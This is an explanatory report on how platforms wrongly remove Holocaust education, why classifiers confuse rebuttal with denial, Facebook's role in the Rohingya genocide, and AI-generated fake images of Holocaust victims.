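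YouTube's 2019 rule against Nazi and supremacist videos affected history teachers on the day the company announced it. Scott Allsop, who taught at a British school in Romania, had been publishing revision aids for 15 years when he learned by email that YouTube had permanently suspended his channel for hate speech. He told Roberts, in *Teacher's GCSE history videos banned over 'hate speech'*, that only a small part of the channel dealt with Nazi Germany. That part included footage of speeches by Hitler and Joseph Goebbels. He knew of two other history teachers who had lost their channels that day. YouTube restored his after an appeal. Allsop still supported the crackdown, though he pointed out that teachers cannot explain Nazi rhetoric without showing it.

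In October 2020, the day after Facebook announced its ban on Holocaust denial, it removed a post by Izabella Tabarovsky, a journalist who writes about Soviet Jewry. The post promoted her 2019 article "Most Jews Weren't Murdered In Death Camps", which argued that remembrance neglects the millions killed elsewhere, including her own relatives at Babyn Yar in Kyiv. Facebook restored the post more than six months later, after a reporter asked about it, according to JTA's *Social media companies say they ban Holocaust denial*. It never explained the removal, but the first four words of the headline read like denial when taken alone. The article was about the mass shootings, which are mostly missing from search engines' pictures of the Holocaust.

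Mistaken removals of educational posts rose sharply when the ban began, according to JTA's *Meta's Oversight Board urges improved distinction between hate speech and criticism* (2023). Meta has not published figures showing the size of the increase. In March 2021 Facebook disabled the account of the Norwegian Center for Holocaust and Minority Studies for five days, along with those of 12 employees.

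The USHMM told JTA that Facebook also often rejected its advertisements, including one with a photograph of children wearing the yellow star in the 1930s. The museum wanted to explain the badge because anti-vaccine protesters had begun to wear it. Appeals could take days, and by then the news that had prompted the advertisement had often passed. A Jewish federation in Florida lost its Hanukkah campaign against antisemitism. Israel Hayom's *Is Facebook profiting from Holocaust analogies linked to anti-vax ads?* (2021) quotes a letter in which the federation's officials wrote that this was presumably because the advertisements contained the words "hate" and "antisemitism". In 2022 Facebook blocked advertisements for *Beautiful Blue Eyes*, a Holocaust film by a son of survivors, according to JNS's *Jewish director says Facebook banning ads for his Holocaust film was shameful*.

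In June 2026 Facebook permanently disabled the account of Joel Glaser, who runs a network of public radio stations in Minnesota. His latest post linked to a television report about Walter Levy, a 104-year-old survivor who fled Germany in the late 1930s. Facebook cited its rules on child sexual exploitation but did not identify the offending post, according to The Forward. It also took down a Minnesota history page with more than 10,000 followers because Glaser administered it. FOX 9's *Facebook bans Minnesota radio exec after AI flags news posts* reports that Glaser suspects software confused the survivor's story with a missing-child alert he had also shared. If the alert alone caused the ban, this is not a case of suppressed Holocaust education.

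TikTok made a comparable mistake that spring when it removed a British fact-checker's video on how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, citing a rule against violent and criminal behaviour, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026).

Several of these mistakes came from rules about nudity, children or violence. Facebook deleted the Auschwitz photograph two years before it banned denial, so a looser rule on denial would not have prevented the deletion.

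### Why filters confuse rebuttal with denial

Philosophers distinguish between using a claim, as a denier does, and mentioning it, as a historian does to rebut it. Software often misses this use–mention distinction because both texts contain the same words. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested several models on pairs of harmful statements and replies that refuted them. One reply began, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

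| Model | Task | Rebuttals wrongly flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | Hate speech | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | Hate speech | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hate speech | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | Hate speech | 9% | 20% |
| RoBERTa fake news | Misinformation | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Misinformation | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | Misinformation | 10% | 8% |

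ToxiGen HateBERT flagged 24 per cent of the rebuttals but only 22 per cent of the hateful statements, so it could not tell them apart. GPT-4 did much better. It wrongly flagged 16 per cent of rebuttals when it also misjudged, in a separate question, whether the rebuttal used or mentioned the harmful words, and 5 per cent when it judged this correctly. That supports the researchers' explanation of the errors. The hate-speech results have margins of error of several percentage points. The researchers also chose hard cases, so an ordinary post about a museum visit would probably cause fewer mistakes.

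Commercial filters have the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five moderation services with more than five million queries and found that they often relied on words for identity groups to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged counter-speech and content about Jewish people.

In January 2023, an Instagram user in Turkey shared a video in which the rapper Ye praised Hitler and denied that Hitler had killed six million Jews. The video then cut to a television reporter who condemned Ye and said members of the reporter's family had been killed in the Holocaust. Instagram removed the video for praising Hitler and for hate speech, and restored it only after the Oversight Board raised the case, according to the Board's *Responding to antisemitism* (2024). Half of the video was denial, so a system that assessed only that half would have classified it correctly but missed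 the reporter's condemnation.

Platforms also remove Holocaust photographs by mistake because some contain nudity. Yfat Barak-Cheney of the World Jewish Congress told JTA that machines remove 98 or 99 per cent of nudity before it reaches a platform, because they can recognise it without understanding tone or context. A photograph of naked prisoners therefore falls under one of the rules that need the least human judgement to enforce.

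Newer language models have not solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general models and four moderation systems on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and none reliably agreed with members of those groups. The moderation systems had no clear advantage. Reclaimed slurs may be harder to judge than Holocaust education, because their meaning depends on who is speaking, whereas the text of a rebuttal of denial usually shows that it is a rebuttal.

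### What error rates mean when denial is rare

Even a fairly accurate filter can remove more legitimate posts than denial. The hypothetical calculation below assumes a million posts about the Holocaust and a filter that catches 90 per cent of denial and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else.

| Share of posts that are denial | Denial removed | Legitimate posts removed | Legitimate share of removals |
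|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 72,000 | 46,000 | 39% |
| 3% | 27,000 | 48,500 | 64% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 92% |

In general, if *p* is the share of denial, *c* the share of denial that the filter catches and *f* the share of legitimate posts it wrongly flags:

legitimate share of removals = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

The first two rows use the shares of denial and distortion that UNESCO and the United Nations found in their Facebook and Instagram samples, and the third uses Facebook's share of outright denial. The filter is equally accurate in every row, but the share of its removals that are mistakes rises because there is less denial to find and more legitimate content to misjudge. A successful ban would also raise that share by making denial rarer. To keep it below 10 per cent when 3 per cent of posts are denial, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 3 legitimate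 posts in 1,000.

The assumed error rates are not pessimistic. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) tested language models on posts that an expert had labelled. The best model, Gemma 4, classified 88 per cent of them correctly. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed posts and false alarms, was 83 per cent. If half of its mistakes were false alarms, it caught about 83 per cent of antisemitic posts and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the rest. The imaginary filter is assumed to catch more antisemitic posts and wrongly flag fewer others.

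Companies can trade missed violations for wrongful removals, or the reverse, by changing how confident a filter must be before it acts. Meta lowered that threshold after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Its systems then missed fewer violations but became more likely to remove permitted posts about the conflict, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*.

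### Promotion and suppression compared

Suppose someone sees 100 items about the Holocaust, of which 10 deny it and 90 are accurate. If a platform doubles the number of denial items, the person sees 20 denial items out of 110. If it instead halves the number of accurate items, the person sees 10 out of 55. Denial's share rises from 10 to 18 per cent either way, because the share depends only on the ratio of denial to accurate items. But the person sees more denial items only in the first case.

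The two changes therefore do equal harm only if people's belief in denial depends on its share of the posts they see. That could happen if people judge how respectable an idea is by how often they see it compared with competing ideas. If instead each denial post has its own small chance of persuading a reader, doubling the number of denial posts doubles the danger, while removing accurate posts has no effect. Accurate posts may also undo some of the damage, in which case suppressing them does harm that counting denial posts cannot detect.

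The effect of removing educational material also depends on what replaces it. A feed might replace a deleted lesson with a football clip, which leaves the amount of denial unchanged. When a search engine drops a museum's page, every lower result moves up one place. When someone searches for a denier's slogan, the page that enters the top ten may be another denial page, in which case suppression directly increases exposure to denial.

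Removing an accurate item does the most damage where such items are scarce. If a student has seen one denial post and one rebuttal, a second denial post raises denial's share from 50 to 67 per cent, but removing the rebuttal raises it to 100. If the rebuttal was the only reliable page for a search phrase, removing it also creates a data void for everyone who later searches for that phrase. By contrast, deleting one of a thousand biographies of Anne Frank changes little. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Engaging Young People on Social Media*, many people who use the museum's online resources get their only accurate information about the Holocaust there. The museum gives no figure, but the claim is plausible for teenagers who have had no lessons on the subject.

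Suppression is also harder to detect than denial, because a missing post can't be captured in a screenshot or found by an audit that counts hateful items in a feed. Even the post's owner may not know. In April 2024 Facebook told the Auschwitz Museum that 21 of its posts, all tributes to individual victims, had broken rules on matters such as hate speech, nudity and incitement, and that it had moved them lower in the feed. Meta then said that it had sent the notices by mistake and had never demoted the posts. According to Notes from Poland's *Facebook apologises for flagging Auschwitz Museum's posts as violating community standards* (2024), the museum maintained that Facebook had removed at least one post, about Jewish children from an orphanage in Izieu, with no means of appeal. Only Meta's ranking records could show whether fewer people saw the posts.

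Accurate posts can also become scarcer without any moderation error. Holocaust Centre North, a British museum, stopped posting on X because it considered the platform's current ownership incompatible with its values, according to the museum's *Not One More Word*. The museum left its old posts online.

### Whether counter-speech changes minds

The case against suppression is stronger if rebuttals work. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive one of three kinds of reply or none. Replies that appealed to empathy for the targets led users to delete more of their old hate speech (by 0.2 standard deviations) and post less of it over the next four weeks (by 0.1 standard deviations). Humour and warnings about consequences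 had no consistent effect. The changes in posting were small, and the experiment did not measure beliefs.

Fact-checking experiments are more useful for judging the effect on readers. For *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the improvement remained more than two weeks later.

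Taken at face value, these figures suggest that someone who has already seen a false claim loses more from missing the correction than from seeing the claim again. If so, the amount of denial isn't all that matters. But the researchers showed participants the fact-check, while most people who see denial on a platform may never come across a reply. Most accurate posts about the Holocaust, including the Auschwitz Museum's tributes, also don't answer a particular claim, so removing them may matter less than removing a direct rebuttal. Neither experiment tested Holocaust denial. Deniers often regard museums and historians as part of the conspiracy, so the results probably apply better to a confused teenager than to a committed denier.

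### Whether platforms suppress Jewish voices

Some Jewish writers believe these removals are deliberate or reflect a bias against Jews. In JNS's *The data makes it undeniable*, a 2026 opinion article, a Jewish creator describes losing the income from a Facebook page after someone filed a copyright claim in Disney's name from a Gmail address. Facebook rejected the appeal within minutes. The case is good evidence that strangers can abuse the copyright system, but it does not show that Facebook treats Jewish creators worse than others. Most of the article's statistics concern antisemitic posts that Meta left up, such as those in the ADL's reporting test, and do not show that Meta removes Jewish users' own posts more often.

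A 2015 experiment was better designed to detect bias. Shurat HaDin, an Israeli legal organisation, created two nearly identical Facebook pages called Stop Palestinians and Stop Israelis, filled both with inflammatory messages and reported them. In *Facebook Can Silence Jewish Voices, But Apparently Can't Find the Nazis*, Silbiger (2026) recounts that Facebook removed Stop Palestinians for threatening violence but left Stop Israelis up. Once the experiment became public, Facebook removed the second page too and admitted a mistake. The comparison was fair because only the target of the threats changed, but with a single pair of pages, two reviewers with different standards could have produced the same result. The experiment also tested how Facebook handled threats against Israelis, not whether it removed posts by Jews.

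*Lost in Moderation* offers firmer evidence that filters make too many mistakes on content about Jewish people, but the same services also made too many on content about Black, Muslim and LGBTQ people. Software that reacts to the word "Jewish" would produce this pattern without any intention to silence Jews. Pro-Palestinian users have similar complaints. Biddle's *Instagram Censored Image of Gaza Hospital Bombing, Claims It's Too Sexual* (2023) reports that Instagram and Facebook removed photographs said to show the bombing of a Gaza hospital as too sexual. Bernama's *Youtube Restores Pro-Palestinian US Activist's Account After Backlash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 YouTube suspended a pro-Palestinian activist, rejected his appeal and then reinstated him after a public outcry. Jewish users have good grounds to complain about frequent errors, but the evidence for a policy of suppression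 is weak.

### Whether some wrongful removals are an acceptable price

Some Holocaust organisations would rather lose a few educational posts than leave denial online. Barak-Cheney told JTA in 2021 that the World Jewish Congress hesitated to complain about excessive removals, because asking platforms to allow more content would conflict with its demand that they remove harmful posts. Pawel Sawicki, the Auschwitz Museum's spokesman, thought the loss of educational posts at least showed that platforms were acting. The museum had not lost any of its own posts by then. After Facebook flagged 21 of the museum's posts three years later, the museum called the company's actions "offensive to the memory of the victims".

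Mark Zuckerberg thought mistaken removals were doing too much harm when he loosened Meta's enforcement in January 2025, but the company gave no examples of them or data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). By October 2026, Luc Bernard, a Holocaust educator who works with Meta, was complaining to Cregor that the company seemed to have no moderation team left. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the change kept many Holocaust lessons from being removed by mistake or only left more denial online.

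In the calculation with 3 per cent denial, the filter removes about 1.8 legitimate posts for every denial post. That might be tolerable if Meta restored them within an hour, but not if it took six months, as it did for Tabarovsky. The acceptable error rate also varies with the setting. In July 2024, three months after its dispute with Facebook, the Auschwitz Museum announced that it would use AI to moderate hateful comments on its own pages (*Stop Hate Speech Online*, 2024). Wrongly hiding a reader's comment there does much less harm than removing the educational post above it.

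### Appeals, exemptions and human review

Appeals correct some mistakes but not others. Glaser had to scan his face and had no chance to explain his posts. He told FOX 9 that two hours later Facebook said it would review his information, and one minute after that it rejected the appeal. His accounts were still disabled in July. TikTok also rejected Full Fact's appeal, but reinstated the video after Full Fact published its complaint. Facebook restored the posts of Tabarovsky and the Anne Frank Center only after public or press attention, which most users cannot attract.

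In June 2026 the Oversight Board asked Meta to let people give written reasons when they appeal against a disabled account and to prioritize human review in difficult cases. The Board had received more than 750 public comments, according to its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. Many commenters believed that software had decided even their appeals, Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports. After Meta wrongly removed posts during an awareness week for eating disorders, the Board similarly asked it, in *Protect Speech During Awareness-Raising Events*, to let users explain why an exception covers their post. The same change could help museums around Holocaust Remembrance Day.

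A successful appeal may restore one post without correcting the cause of its removal. Meta keeps a database of banned images and automatically removes copies of them. The database once contained a political cartoon about police violence in Colombia. According to The Verge, 215 people appealed against the cartoon's removal, and 98 per cent of them won. Meta could have taken the cartoon out of the database after the first few successful appeals, so that the others would not have had to appeal.

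Exemptions for museums would be simple to run, because platforms could verify a short list of institutions. The World Jewish Congress already has an informal version, in which it sends platforms the posts for its annual #WeRemember campaign for approval in advance. Nobody has published results on how many removals this prevents. A museum exemption would not have helped Tabarovsky, Allsop or the Kazakh group that lost its testimony from Xinjiang, since none of them was a museum. Meta's rules exempt posts that share hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, if users "clearly indicate their intent". Instagram removed the video about Ye even though it met this requirement.

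Human review would help more if it came before removal. Suppose that 3 per cent of the posts the imaginary filter screens are denial, and that reviewers check all 75,500 posts it flags and judge nine in ten correctly. They would save 43,650 legitimate posts, and the share of removals that are mistakes would fall from 64 to 17 per cent. But they would also let some denial through, so the system would catch 81 per cent of it instead of 90. Real reviewers make this mistake too, as two of them did when they cleared the Squidward post.

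Better instructions for the software may reduce both errors. Gligorić and colleagues found that prompts explaining the difference between use and mention significantly reduced mistakes, although *Policy Over Purpose* concludes that definitions alone are not enough for judging reclaimed slurs.

Choosing among these remedies requires data on mistakes, which the Oversight Board requested after the Squidward case. Meta has since built a new system to measure how precisely it enforces its rules, but by May 2026 it had not given the Board any data from it, according to the Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*. The Board had also asked Meta to continuously check a representative sample of automated removals and reverse the mistakes. That would find wrongly removed lessons whose owners never appealed, but the Board considers the request unaddressed.

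## Facebook and the Rohingya

In Myanmar, Facebook's systems helped spread posts attacking the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In September 2017, while soldiers were burning Rohingya villages, Facebook also removed posts by activists who were documenting the attacks. Most of the hateful posts appeared before or during the killing, so researchers have asked whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence as well as to the denial that followed.

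### The attacks of 2017 and the court's ruling

Most of Myanmar's Rohingya lived in the north of Rakhine State, near the border with Bangladesh, under laws that restricted their citizenship, marriages and births. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked police and army posts. The security forces responded with what they called clearance operations. They killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, over 80 per cent of those living in the area, into Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022).

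The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and found that the attacks had destroyed all or part of about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026) reports that the court had never before found a state responsible for genocide. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) notes that in 2007 the court ruled only that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica.

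The judges disagreed about intent. The majority was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces meant to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya. All six dissenters accepted that the forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought a plan to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively could also explain what happened.

The judgment cannot be appealed, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Myanmar must let the Rohingya return safely, restore or replace their property, and investigate those suspected of the crimes. It has two years to report on the property it has returned and the compensation it proposes. But the court cannot enforce these orders, as PBS News reports in *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide* (2026).

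### Denial and propaganda on the army's own pages

Myanmar's leaders used Facebook to deny the crimes while their forces were committing them. On 1 September 2017 Min Aung Hlaing, then head of the army, wrote on his page, "We openly declare that absolutely, our country has no Rohingya race". Officials usually call the Rohingya "Bengalis", which implies that they are immigrants. In November the army announced on Facebook that an internal inquiry had cleared its soldiers of killing Rohingya villagers, raping women and burning homes, the BBC reported.

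Myanmar denied genocidal intent in court. It said its forces had been fighting terrorists, and its representative told the judges in January 2026 that a finding of genocide would leave "an indelible stain" on the country, according to The Muslim News. The court accepted that ARSA had attacked first, but found many features of Myanmar's operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". The government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

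The army also secretly ran a network of pages, some of which appeared to be about celebrities or entertainment. In 2024, UN investigators reported on 43 such pages and about 10,000 posts from July to December 2017. They concluded that the campaign was part of a broader strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes eight paragraphs to the network. Staschen (2026) quotes the court's finding that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through it.

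The judges used this hate speech as evidence of genocidal intent. deHahn (2026) reports in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* that they wrote that the state's conduct had portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat". But they also ruled, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. Incitement is a crime whether or not anyone acts on it, so that ruling does not settle whether the posts led to violence.

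### How Facebook's ranking spread the posts

The army's network is evidence of who wrote much of the hatred, but not of how much Facebook added to its reach. When Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts linked to the military in August 2018, they had almost 12 million followers in total, though many people probably followed more than one. With that many followers, the army could reach a large part of the country without recommendations.

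Amnesty argues that Facebook did a great deal to help spread hatred of the Rohingya. It calls the platform's ranking and recommendation systems "content-shaping algorithms" and describes two main ways they spread hatred. The feed ranked posts higher when they provoked furious comments. Recommendations for groups, pages and videos then brought such posts to people who didn't follow the page that published them.

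The best evidence about Myanmar itself concerns Facebook's "up next" feature, which suggested another video when someone finished one. Staff called this chaining. Amnesty cites an internal document about a video featuring Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for preaching against Muslims. More than 70 per cent of the video's views came from chaining, so most of the people who saw it had not looked for it.

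The 70 per cent figure needs to be compared with chaining's usual share of views. If chaining also supplied 70 per cent of the views of cookery and football videos, Facebook treated the monk's video like any other. If it normally supplied 30 per cent, an ordinary video would get about 13 views from chaining for every 30 from other sources, while the monk's video got 70. Facebook would then have promoted the monk's video more than five times as heavily. In both cases Facebook showed the video to people who had not asked for it, but only the second would mean that its system favoured hatred.

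The other documents are more general. They come from the Facebook Papers, which the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

| Date | What Meta's staff wrote | Relevance to Myanmar in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "Our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism | Written before the attacks, but about other countries |
| July 2019 | Meta acts on about 2% of hate speech on the platform | Concerns removal, not ranking |
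| August 2019 | "Compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement help hate speech flourish | Describes the platform in general, two years later |
| December 2019 | Meta should stop giving harmful posts "unnatural distribution" | Describes the platform in general, two years later |

The 2016 research is the most important evidence of what Meta knew, because it predates the attacks. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that the research concerned extremist groups in Germany, and that Facebook's recommendations accounted for 64 per cent of decisions to join them. Meta therefore had reason to expect the same problem elsewhere, but the research did not measure what Burmese users saw.

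Facebook also changed its ranking in January 2018 to give more weight to interactions such as comments. Much of the later criticism from inside the company concerns that version, which did not exist when the army attacked. The earlier feed also rewarded engagement, so Amnesty's explanation remains likely, but the documents do not show how many more people saw anti-Rohingya posts than would have in a chronological feed.

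### The "flower speech" stickers

One attempt to counter hatred may have spread it further. Burmese activists had started a campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", to discourage hateful language, and Facebook supported it by releasing a set of digital stickers. The activists describe what happened next as follows:

1. A user who saw a hateful post added a flower sticker to it as a peaceful protest.
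2. Facebook's system recorded the sticker as engagement and could not tell that the user objected to the post.
3. The extra engagement raised the post's rank.
4. More people saw the post, including some who added stickers of their own.

Amnesty's source for this is an activist who helped promote the campaign. The activist said the algorithm counted the stickers as another sign that people were enjoying a post. This account fits what is known about engagement ranking, and someone who worked with Facebook on the stickers was well placed to notice a problem. But activists could not see the ranking scores. They would also have put stickers on posts that were already popular, so the posts with the most stickers would have had large audiences even if the stickers had no effect.

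Facebook could have tested this by ranking a random half of the posts that received stickers as if they had none, then comparing how many people saw each half. Ignoring stickers when ranking all posts would have fixed the problem without ending the campaign.

### A new account in 2021

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and Facebook banned it from the platform later that month. On 23 March, Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates human rights abuses, tested Facebook's page recommendations. It opened a new account with no history and searched for the Burmese name of the armed forces. The first page in the results was a fan page whose name translates as "a gathering of military lovers". The researchers liked it, and Facebook suggested more pages.

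According to the group's report, *Algorithm of harm* (2021), three of the first five suggested pages had broken Facebook's rules since the coup, in posts that included threats against the coup's opponents and praise for violence. Liking one fan page was therefore enough to lead a new user to incitement. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had found a similar pattern among denial pages the year before.

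The test used only one account and five suggestions, and it did not measure how many real users followed the same path. It also concerned violence against protesters, four years after the attacks on the Rohingya. It is useful mainly because it shows that Facebook's software still helped a new user find the military's supporters, even though the company had spent those years promising to do better in Myanmar and had banned the military a month earlier.

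Facebook replied that the ban had made it harder to misuse its services and that it detected 99 per cent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. That percentage leaves out everything Facebook failed to remove. If a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 99 found by its own software and one reported by a user, its rate is 99 per cent even though 900 posts are still online.

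### Whether the posts caused violence

The clearest link between a Facebook post and violence in Myanmar comes from Mandalay, three years before the attacks in Rakhine. In July 2014 a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. The post was probably a cause, because it concerned particular people in a particular city and the violence followed quickly. It is uncertain how much of its audience came from Facebook's ranking and how much from people sharing it with friends.

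The killings of 2017 are harder to attribute to Facebook because soldiers carried out most of them in coordinated operations. Their commanders did not need propaganda to persuade them, since the army itself was producing it. The posts may have had more influence on the civilians who joined the attacks, or on a public that might otherwise have objected. They may also have made soldiers more willing to obey. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant", but recommended an independent investigation into how far Facebook posts had led to real violence.

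Amnesty presents its report as a response to that call and concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm. This is a judgement about corporate responsibility under UN principles, which cover companies that enable or encourage abuse by others as well as those that cause it directly. Amnesty cites repeated warnings from activists between 2012 and 2017, some delivered at Meta's headquarters in California, that the company risked contributing to mass violence. In mid-2014 Meta had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar, based in Dublin. A company can be responsible for ignoring such a risk even if nobody can calculate how many attacks its ranking caused.

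Estimating that number would require comparing places or periods with more and less exposure to the posts. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) made this comparison for Germany. It found that anti-refugee posts on a far-right party's Facebook page were followed by more attacks on refugees in towns where more people used Facebook, and that the link weakened during internet and Facebook outages. Amnesty had no comparable data for Rakhine.

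### Meta's reply

For years Meta described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). In 2018 it admitted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to "foment division and incite offline violence". Meta thereby conceded a failure of moderation but not of ranking, a distinction central to Amnesty's case.

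Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred of the Rohingya. Meta replied that it had invested significantly in Myanmar since then but could not discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits. Rohingya refugees had filed claims against it in Britain and the United States in December 2021. Meta also turned down a request from refugee groups in Bangladesh to fund a $1 million education project in the camps.

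Meta's refusal to discuss the years before 2017 may be legally sensible, but it leaves Amnesty's main allegation unanswered. Meta has the ranking records that could show whether its systems favoured these posts, and it would presumably want to publish them if they showed that its systems did not.

### The removal of Rohingya posts

While anti-Rohingya posts stayed up, Facebook deleted posts by some Rohingya activists. The Daily Beast reported on 18 September 2017 that activists in Myanmar and abroad had lost posts describing attacks on villages, and that Facebook had suspended some of their accounts. Few foreign reporters could enter northern Rakhine at the time, so these posts were among the main sources of news about the attacks. Facebook said it allowed graphic posts that raised awareness of violence and removed those that celebrated it.

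Two days later, *The Guardian* reported that Facebook had classified ARSA as a dangerous organisation and told its moderators to delete anything by the group or praising it. The company said it made the decision because of the group's violence, not at the government's request.

The two reports may be connected. A moderator who had just received the order, and who perhaps could not read Burmese, might have mistaken a report of an attack on a village for support for the group the army said it was fighting. But the order covered praise for ARSA, not accounts of what soldiers had done, and there are at least two other explanations. Pictures of bodies could have broken the rule on graphic violence, and hostile users may have reported the activists in large numbers. Amnesty's researcher on Myanmar told The Daily Beast that there seemed to be a targeted campaign of such reporting, and Atajurt later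 suspected something similar on YouTube.

The link is possible but unproven. The dates are inconclusive because the reports appeared in the same week, but the activists had lost posts before the second one came out. Facebook has not published the reason for each removal, so establishing the link would require its moderation records.

Facebook treated the two sides differently. It banned ARSA within weeks of the August 2017 attacks, but did not ban Min Aung Hlaing, the general accused of directing the massacres, until August 2018. For about eleven months, it prohibited praise for ARSA while letting the general publish freely. Banning ARSA was defensible because the group had killed people, but the same reasoning applied at least as strongly to the army.

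When Facebook removed the military's posts, it also removed evidence from public view. In 2020 The Gambia asked an American court to order Facebook to hand over material it had deleted, and Facebook resisted, citing US privacy law. It did share data with the UN investigators, whose work on the hidden network would have been much harder if Facebook had not kept copies of the pages it took offline.

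### Hate speech in Myanmar in 2026

Human Rights Myanmar, a local campaign group, tested whether Facebook's moderation had improved. From August 2025 to July 2026 it looked for what it calls actionable hate speech, meaning posts that international law permits or requires states to restrict. It found 232 such posts on Facebook, 301 on Telegram and 79 on TikTok, but has so far analysed only the Facebook posts. More than half of these targeted the Rohingya. Most dehumanised people, accused a whole group of crimes or spread invented stories about them, without openly calling for violence.

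The researchers watched each post for a month, reported those still online through the ordinary reporting tool, and appealed rejected reports where Facebook allowed it. More than half of the 232 posts disappeared before the researchers reported them, but more than a third were still up at the end. The reports and appeals therefore led to the removal of at most 37 posts, and at least two-thirds of the posts they reported survived. The ADL had a similar experience with Instagram early in 2026.

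Facebook's rejections arrived after strikingly regular intervals. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that software may have closed some reports at a deadline without anyone assessing them, but says it cannot prove this.

The early deletions are encouraging compared with 2014, when Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking moderator, but Facebook cannot take credit for all of them, because some users may have deleted their own posts and others may have reported posts. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because the researchers reported the most dangerous posts at once and left them out of the figures. The study therefore does not show how well Facebook handles the worst cases. Nor can the figures show how common hate speech is on Facebook, because the researchers found posts partly by searching for keywords.

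Human Rights Myanmar notes that its results coincide with the sharp fall in automated enforcement after Meta changed its policy in January 2025. Without a comparable sample from 2024, it cannot show that the change caused the failures it found. A global policy could still do more damage in Myanmar than elsewhere, because a post that only insults a minority in one country may encourage attacks on a minority in another.

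The group had also planned to measure whether algorithms amplified the hatred. After months of monitoring, it dropped that part because the platforms released too little data for a reliable result. Meta could make such a study possible by publishing how many of each post's views came from recommendations, the figure its staff calculated for the monk's video.

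## AI-made Holocaust images and chatbot answers

Generative AI makes new text and pictures on request, whereas the systems described so far select from existing pages, pictures and posts, most of them made by people. Since 2025, people have used it to fill parts of Facebook with pictures of concentration camp prisoners who never existed. It has also changed how people look things up, because a chatbot writes an answer to a question about the Holocaust instead of listing websites.

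### Invented prisoners on Facebook

In May 2025 journalists noticed Facebook pages that copied the Auschwitz Museum's posts about individual victims and replaced the photographs with AI-made portraits. A page called 90's History gave an artificial face to Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman who died at Auschwitz, according to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025). Other posts showed invented victims. CP24 (2025) reports that one named a curly-haired girl on a tricycle as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz, though no such victim existed.

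The museum called the 90's History posts a "profound act of disrespect" to the dead. It objected in particular to pairing accurate names and dates with fabricated pictures, which makes the posts look reliable.

In August 2025 the BBC traced many of the images to a network of content creators in Pakistan, and found similar accounts in India, Vietnam, Thailand and Nigeria. The creators were trying to earn money from Meta's content monetisation programme, which pays invited users for posts that attract views and engagement. One creator who posted invented Holocaust victims claimed to have made $20,000 from such schemes, and the account appeared to have had 1.2 billion views in four months across all its posts. The BBC could not verify anyone's earnings.

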